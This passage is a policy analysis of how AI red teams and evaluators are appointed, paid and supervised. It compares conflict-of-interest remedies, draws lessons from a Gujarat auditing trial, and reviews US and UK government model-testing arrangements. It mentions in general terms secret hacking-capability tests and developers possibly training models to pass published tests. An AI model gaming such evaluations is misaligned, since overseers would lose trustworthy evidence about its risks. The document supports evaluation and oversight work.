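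The wider recusal makes sense, because a bad result for Anthropic or Google could also benefit OpenAI. But it keeps an experienced evaluator off evaluations at a centre with a small staff, and it can't remove what he knows about how the government tests models. The Foundation presents his government experience as useful for its safety oversight, and it may well be. If the centre worries that this knowledge could also help OpenAI prepare for a test, it can change the parts he has seen.

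### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Bias from a known stake in the system | Stakes that the firm has hidden | Fewer qualified candidates |
| Firewall | Leaks of files and plans between divisions | The parent's interest in both divisions' profits | Separate staff and systems, and regular checks |
| Disclosure | Decisions made in ignorance of a conflict | The bias itself | Paperwork, and some loss of commercial privacy |
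| Duplicate red team | Silence about flaws that another team can find | Blind spots that the teams share | Up to the full price of another test |
| Scoring by the government | Slanted ratings of success and severity | Attacks that the red team never tried | Skilled officials |
| Cooling-off period | Use of fresh inside knowledge after a job change | Shares and other lasting ties | Experts who can't work on some tests for months |
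| Exit clause on change of ownership | A new owner's control of an unfinished test | Influence before the buyer learns of the sale | An interrupted test and a backup team |

Testers have to disclose their ties first, because the government can't act on a tie it doesn't know about. The government then has to act on what it learns, because listing a tester's investors in a report doesn't make the report more accurate.

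The choice between excluding a firm and hiring a duplicate team depends largely on how much the firm would lose by reporting a flaw. Suppose a second team repeats a random quarter of the firm's tests, which adds about 25% to the budget, and finds half of all flaws in the tests it repeats. The chance of catching a concealed flaw is then 12.5%. If the firm's loss when caught, K, is still $5 million, its expected loss from hiding a flaw is $625,000. That is enough to give a firm a reason to report a flaw if reporting would lose it $500,000, but far too little if reporting would lose it $2 million. In the latter case, the government should exclude the firm or repeat many more of its tests.

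Money for repeat tests is easy to cut when a budget is tight. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve to pay for new tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluators could block. They also suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work, where feasible, so that evaluators don't know when someone is checking them. Some work may be duplicated even without such a reserve. DARPA told SABER's bidders that it might hire more than one performer with the same skill, and it could use any overlap to compare their findings.

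A firewall between divisions is most useful for preventing unfair use of information. It does less to keep the testers objective, because the parent company still gains or loses from the result. The government can strengthen the firewall by requiring that the testers' pay not depend on the other division's sales, and that the government receive their report before anyone else in the company can edit it.

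Waiting periods suit knowledge that goes out of date, such as the details of an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues would apply them to people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. A waiting period doesn't remove a financial stake. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company in which they or their immediate family hold direct equity.

Changes of ownership are common enough to plan for. SecurityWeek counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. An exit clause should take effect when the parties sign or announce a deal, because staff who know who their next employer will be may change their behaviour before the deal completes. Accenture announced its purchase of Faculty 69 days before completing it. Requiring notice of earlier talks would be better still, but confidentiality agreements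 may prevent it.

For a $100,000 test, the benefits office can afford only some of these protections. It should require disclosure, exclude firms with a stake in any of the assistants it is comparing, and have its own staff reproduce the serious findings and rate their severity. It should also collect the red team's logs and attack files every week, so that another team can take over if a supplier buys the firm halfway through.

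## Who pays, appoints and supervises the testers

A red team can have a reason to report leniently on a supplier even if it sells no defences and owns no shares in that supplier. Suppose a small testing firm makes a profit of $50,000 on each evaluation and expects eight more from the same AI developer. If a harsh report creates a 25% chance of losing all eight, its expected cost to the firm is $100,000, twice the profit from the evaluation it describes. The firm may also need the developer's permission to test its next model before release.

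Testers can depend on a government in much the same way. A university group funded mainly by defence contracts may hesitate to embarrass the agency that awards them. If the agency must approve publications, as in SABER, it can also stop an unwelcome result from being published.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading AI developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Of these, 68% were internal. The same few outsiders appeared repeatedly, and some outsiders received funding from the developers they helped to evaluate. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose.

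Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation broadly enough to cover these pressures. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods and interpret and report the results without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power, funding or access. They also need the means to run tests and keep repeating them over time.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how payment and appointment affect testers comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each plant in the trial would normally choose and pay a private auditor.

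The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, would cost roughly 40,000.

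The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- **Appointment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
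- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

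Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new arrangement, that rate was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements, so differences in honesty between firms cannot explain it. The same firm reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose or paid it and somebody checked its work. A government that vets its red teams carefully but lets suppliers hire them could still get biased reports.

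Higher pay alone would probably not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor could have earned more by keeping the money and inventing the readings, but the back-checks made this risky. Back-checks alone would also have been weak, because plants could still have favoured lenient auditors. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

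### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors. AI testing has the same basic problem, because the tester depends on the company it tests, but some of the four changes transfer better than others.

Random appointment is useful wherever there are enough qualified testers. If the benefits office draws a red team by lot, the supplier can't reward a lenient team with more work, and the $100,000 penalty in the earlier example disappears. But Gujarat had dozens of certified firms doing a standard job, with more capacity than the trial needed. If there are only three qualified AI testers, a developer could easily stay on good terms with all of them. A lottery among every kind of tester might also assign a chatbot specialist to test a drone. The office should first exclude teams that lack the right skills or have a conflict of interest,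 then draw from those left.

The government could pay red teams centrally by charging every supplier in a competition the same testing fee. Setting the price is harder than it was in Gujarat, where an auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons. A red team can always try another attack, so a flat fee encourages it to stop early. The contract should set a minimum number of hours and require logs of how the team spent them.

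Back-checks work well for verifying tests that a team says it ran. Suppose a team reports the results of 100 fixed tests but invented 10 of those results. If an independent group reruns 20 of the tests at random, it has about a 90% chance of including at least one with an invented result. Back-checking is easier for AI than for factory emissions, because an office can keep an unchanged copy of a model, while emissions vary from day to day. But rerunning old tests can't reveal an attack that the team never tried.

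The accuracy bonus is the measure least suited to AI red teaming. Agreement is a reasonable sign of accuracy when two people measure the same pollutant in the same place, because they should get similar numbers. But two good red teams may find entirely different flaws, so a bonus for agreement would punish the team that found something new. An office that wants a bonus could base it on flaws that others reproduce, weighted by severity.

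Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, with measures ranging from warning letters to cutting off a plant's electricity. It kept the harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants improved most. A truthful report on an AI model may have less effect if nobody can make the developer respond.

### Do AI companies act on what testers find?

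For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors searched for public evidence that companies had responded to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety policies.

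For 154 of 179 findings (86%) that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a measure counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that quietly repaired a flaw, or announced a new filter without crediting the tester, would count as not having responded. Companies may have good reasons to keep some repairs quiet, since a detailed account can help attackers. The true rate of repair could therefore be much higher than the figure suggests, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

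A government that pays for a test can avoid this uncertainty through its contracts. Besides setting repair deadlines, the benefits office could require its supplier to answer each serious finding in writing, even one it disputes, and could withhold payment if the supplier did nothing. If the government does not buy the model, it would need a law or a voluntary agreement with similar terms. The Belfer researchers also recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

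### Proposals for supervising evaluators

AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, evaluators need enough model access, computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. At a minimum, they must be able to send the model questions they choose. A government could copy these conditions into a test agreement almost unchanged.

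A standard of this kind helps testers who already have access. Adan and colleagues ask who can get and keep that access. They examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed some of the tasks, but the records do not show that it ran a model.

Brundage and colleagues want a profession of private auditors with access to developers' confidential information. To supervise the profession, they propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

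The American model only partly solves the problem, because public companies still pay their own auditors. Gujarat's auditors also needed accreditation and faced time limits and possible punishment, but many still filed false reports. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Until someone finds one that works for AI, a supervisor would need to repeat some of the auditors' tests as well as inspect their paperwork.

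Kalkar and colleagues discuss "independent verification organisations", licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They object that most plans concentrate on catastrophic risks from the leading companies' models and neglect the systems that ordinary organisations build with them. They argue that a verdict should apply only to a specific version used for a specific purpose. A good result for the model inside the benefits assistant would therefore not count as a good result for the assistant.

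They also think legislators, and not the evaluators, should decide which risks need regulation. American legislators have started to act, though they disagree about whether testing should be compulsory:

| Measure | Stage | What it provides for | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | A state agency designates qualified evaluators | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Independent auditors examine large developers every year from 2028 | Yes |
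| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department assess large developers every six months | Yes |

A voluntary scheme is easier to start while evaluators are scarce, but the developers with the most to hide can stay out. A compulsory scheme prevents that, but if every large developer needs an audit by a fixed date and few firms can do the work, those firms may hire inexperienced staff and rush the audits.

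Outsiders can also test from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Such evaluators can see far more than a team that works through a website, but they rely on the company for their access and daily working conditions. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already put the evaluators' independence at risk. A government that uses their reports should therefore ask for the unedited versions.

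Many people who make these proposals stand to gain from them, because compulsory testing would bring their organisations more work. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the paper on verification organisations was written by people who work for evaluation bodies such as Humane Intelligence. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, suggests that evaluation companies should only sell a technical service, while government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry hire and direct them. He also argues that evaluators have incentives to look for frightening new abilities, because such findings attract attention from the media and company founders. A buyer can correct for this by setting the questions itself, provided its staff know what to ask.

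### The US government's own tests

Leicht's remedy depends on having a government institute that is itself independent. In the United States that has become less certain. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to set up two things:

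- a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, which the NSA's director uses to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models"
- a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government and the developers choose the partners together.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

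*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House met the August deadline but kept the framework secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Even so, the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

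CAISSI also stopped publishing reports on what leading models can do. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop. In August, Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the November story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had lost two directors since April, one within days of being hired, and the head of NIST was running it temporarily.

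### Arguments for and against central control

The official argument is based on national security. Trump wrote in the order that advanced AI raises security issues that require coordinated action across agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that early access is meant to give agencies time to test a model for offensive and defensive uses before its public release. Secrecy also has practical benefits, because a published hacking test could show attackers which methods work, and developers could train their models to pass it.

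Closer ties to the White House might help CAISSI too. Some people told the Associated Press that such ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which such a small body badly needs. An office close to the president may also find it easier to get a reluctant agency or company to cooperate.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The reports do not show that anyone has done so, but an informal reporting line leaves no clear record of who asked for a change, which makes interference hard to detect. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It pointed instead to Trump's new AI task force and to a report on AI risks that he commissioned from his science advisers.

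The Congressional Research Service notes that the voluntary tests could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. Storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would also create a tempting target for hackers.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint government-sponsored research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because organisations can't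 currently tell what makes them eligible.

Such centres did similar work as examiners for TrojAI, and limits on their outside work keep them from relying on developers' money. But the Defense Department sponsors them and also includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. Adding a university or NIST reviewer with the necessary clearances would help, as would a rule that assessors' disagreements go to Congress in classified form.

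The government could also publish more about each model's testing while keeping the test questions and successful attacks secret. It could state who tested the model, for how long, with what kind of access, and whether the developer had dealt with the serious findings. To prevent quiet suppression, CAISSI could publish this summary by a fixed deadline unless a named official gave a written reason for delay. Car safety regulators routinely publish crash-test results, which don't teach anyone how to cause a crash. AI testers need more secrecy, but they don't need to hide whether a test took place.

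### Britain loses early access

A government can have money, skilled staff and its own rules and still depend on others for access to models. UK AISI faced this problem in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

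A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and it believed it had a right to go first "because they're American companies". The official described this as existing policy for every new leading model. Constantin (2026) had reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

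Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. When it announced the model, the company wrote that only a set of American organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names three further models affected by the reported request: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither had replied to Kelly by publication.

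On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give Britain early access without upsetting the administration. The companies and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

Even a few weeks matter when new models appear so often. Once a model is on sale, UK AISI can test the public version like anyone else, but it still needs the developer to supply a copy without safeguards. It also loses the chance to have serious flaws repaired before the public can exploit them.

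Britain could make pre-release access a legal condition of selling advanced models in the country. UK AISI would then have a right to access instead of relying on goodwill, but a developer that received a conflicting request from Washington might launch later in Britain. An agreement between the two governments would address the conflict more directly. It could let the institutes test at the same time and limit how long either may delay the other. UK AISI can also practise on openly downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw once it has a copy, though these are usually some months behind the best models.

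### When the government is also a customer

Governments buy AI from the companies whose models they test. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The Congressional Research Service describes the memorandum as a companion to the order. The NSA therefore helps decide which models need special treatment while it is part of a security establishment that has been told to use them widely.

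The companies also have two roles, as government suppliers and as advisers on safeguards. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, which were offering ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". A company that sells models to the military may recommend measures that its own products already meet and its competitors' do not, or leave out a measure that would delay a sale.

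The government still has to consult developers, and their military customers have good reason to want flaws found, since an enemy could exploit them. But the risk that developers and customers will play down a flaw is greatest once a department relies on the model. Suppose an army command has spent two years building its supply planning around one company's model, and a red team discovers that an attacker could corrupt the plans. The company could lose the contract, and the commander could lose a working system and have to explain the original choice, so both would have a reason to call the flaw minor.

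The office that buys or uses a model should not appoint or pay the model's red team, or edit the team's report. A separate test authority, whose head the buying office can't dismiss, could appoint the team and pay it from the authority's own budget. The authority could consult developers about possible safeguards, publish a list of those it consulted and their government contracts, and let people with no such contracts approve the final requirements. For secret systems, a cleared inspector or a committee of the legislature could receive the list and the unedited report.
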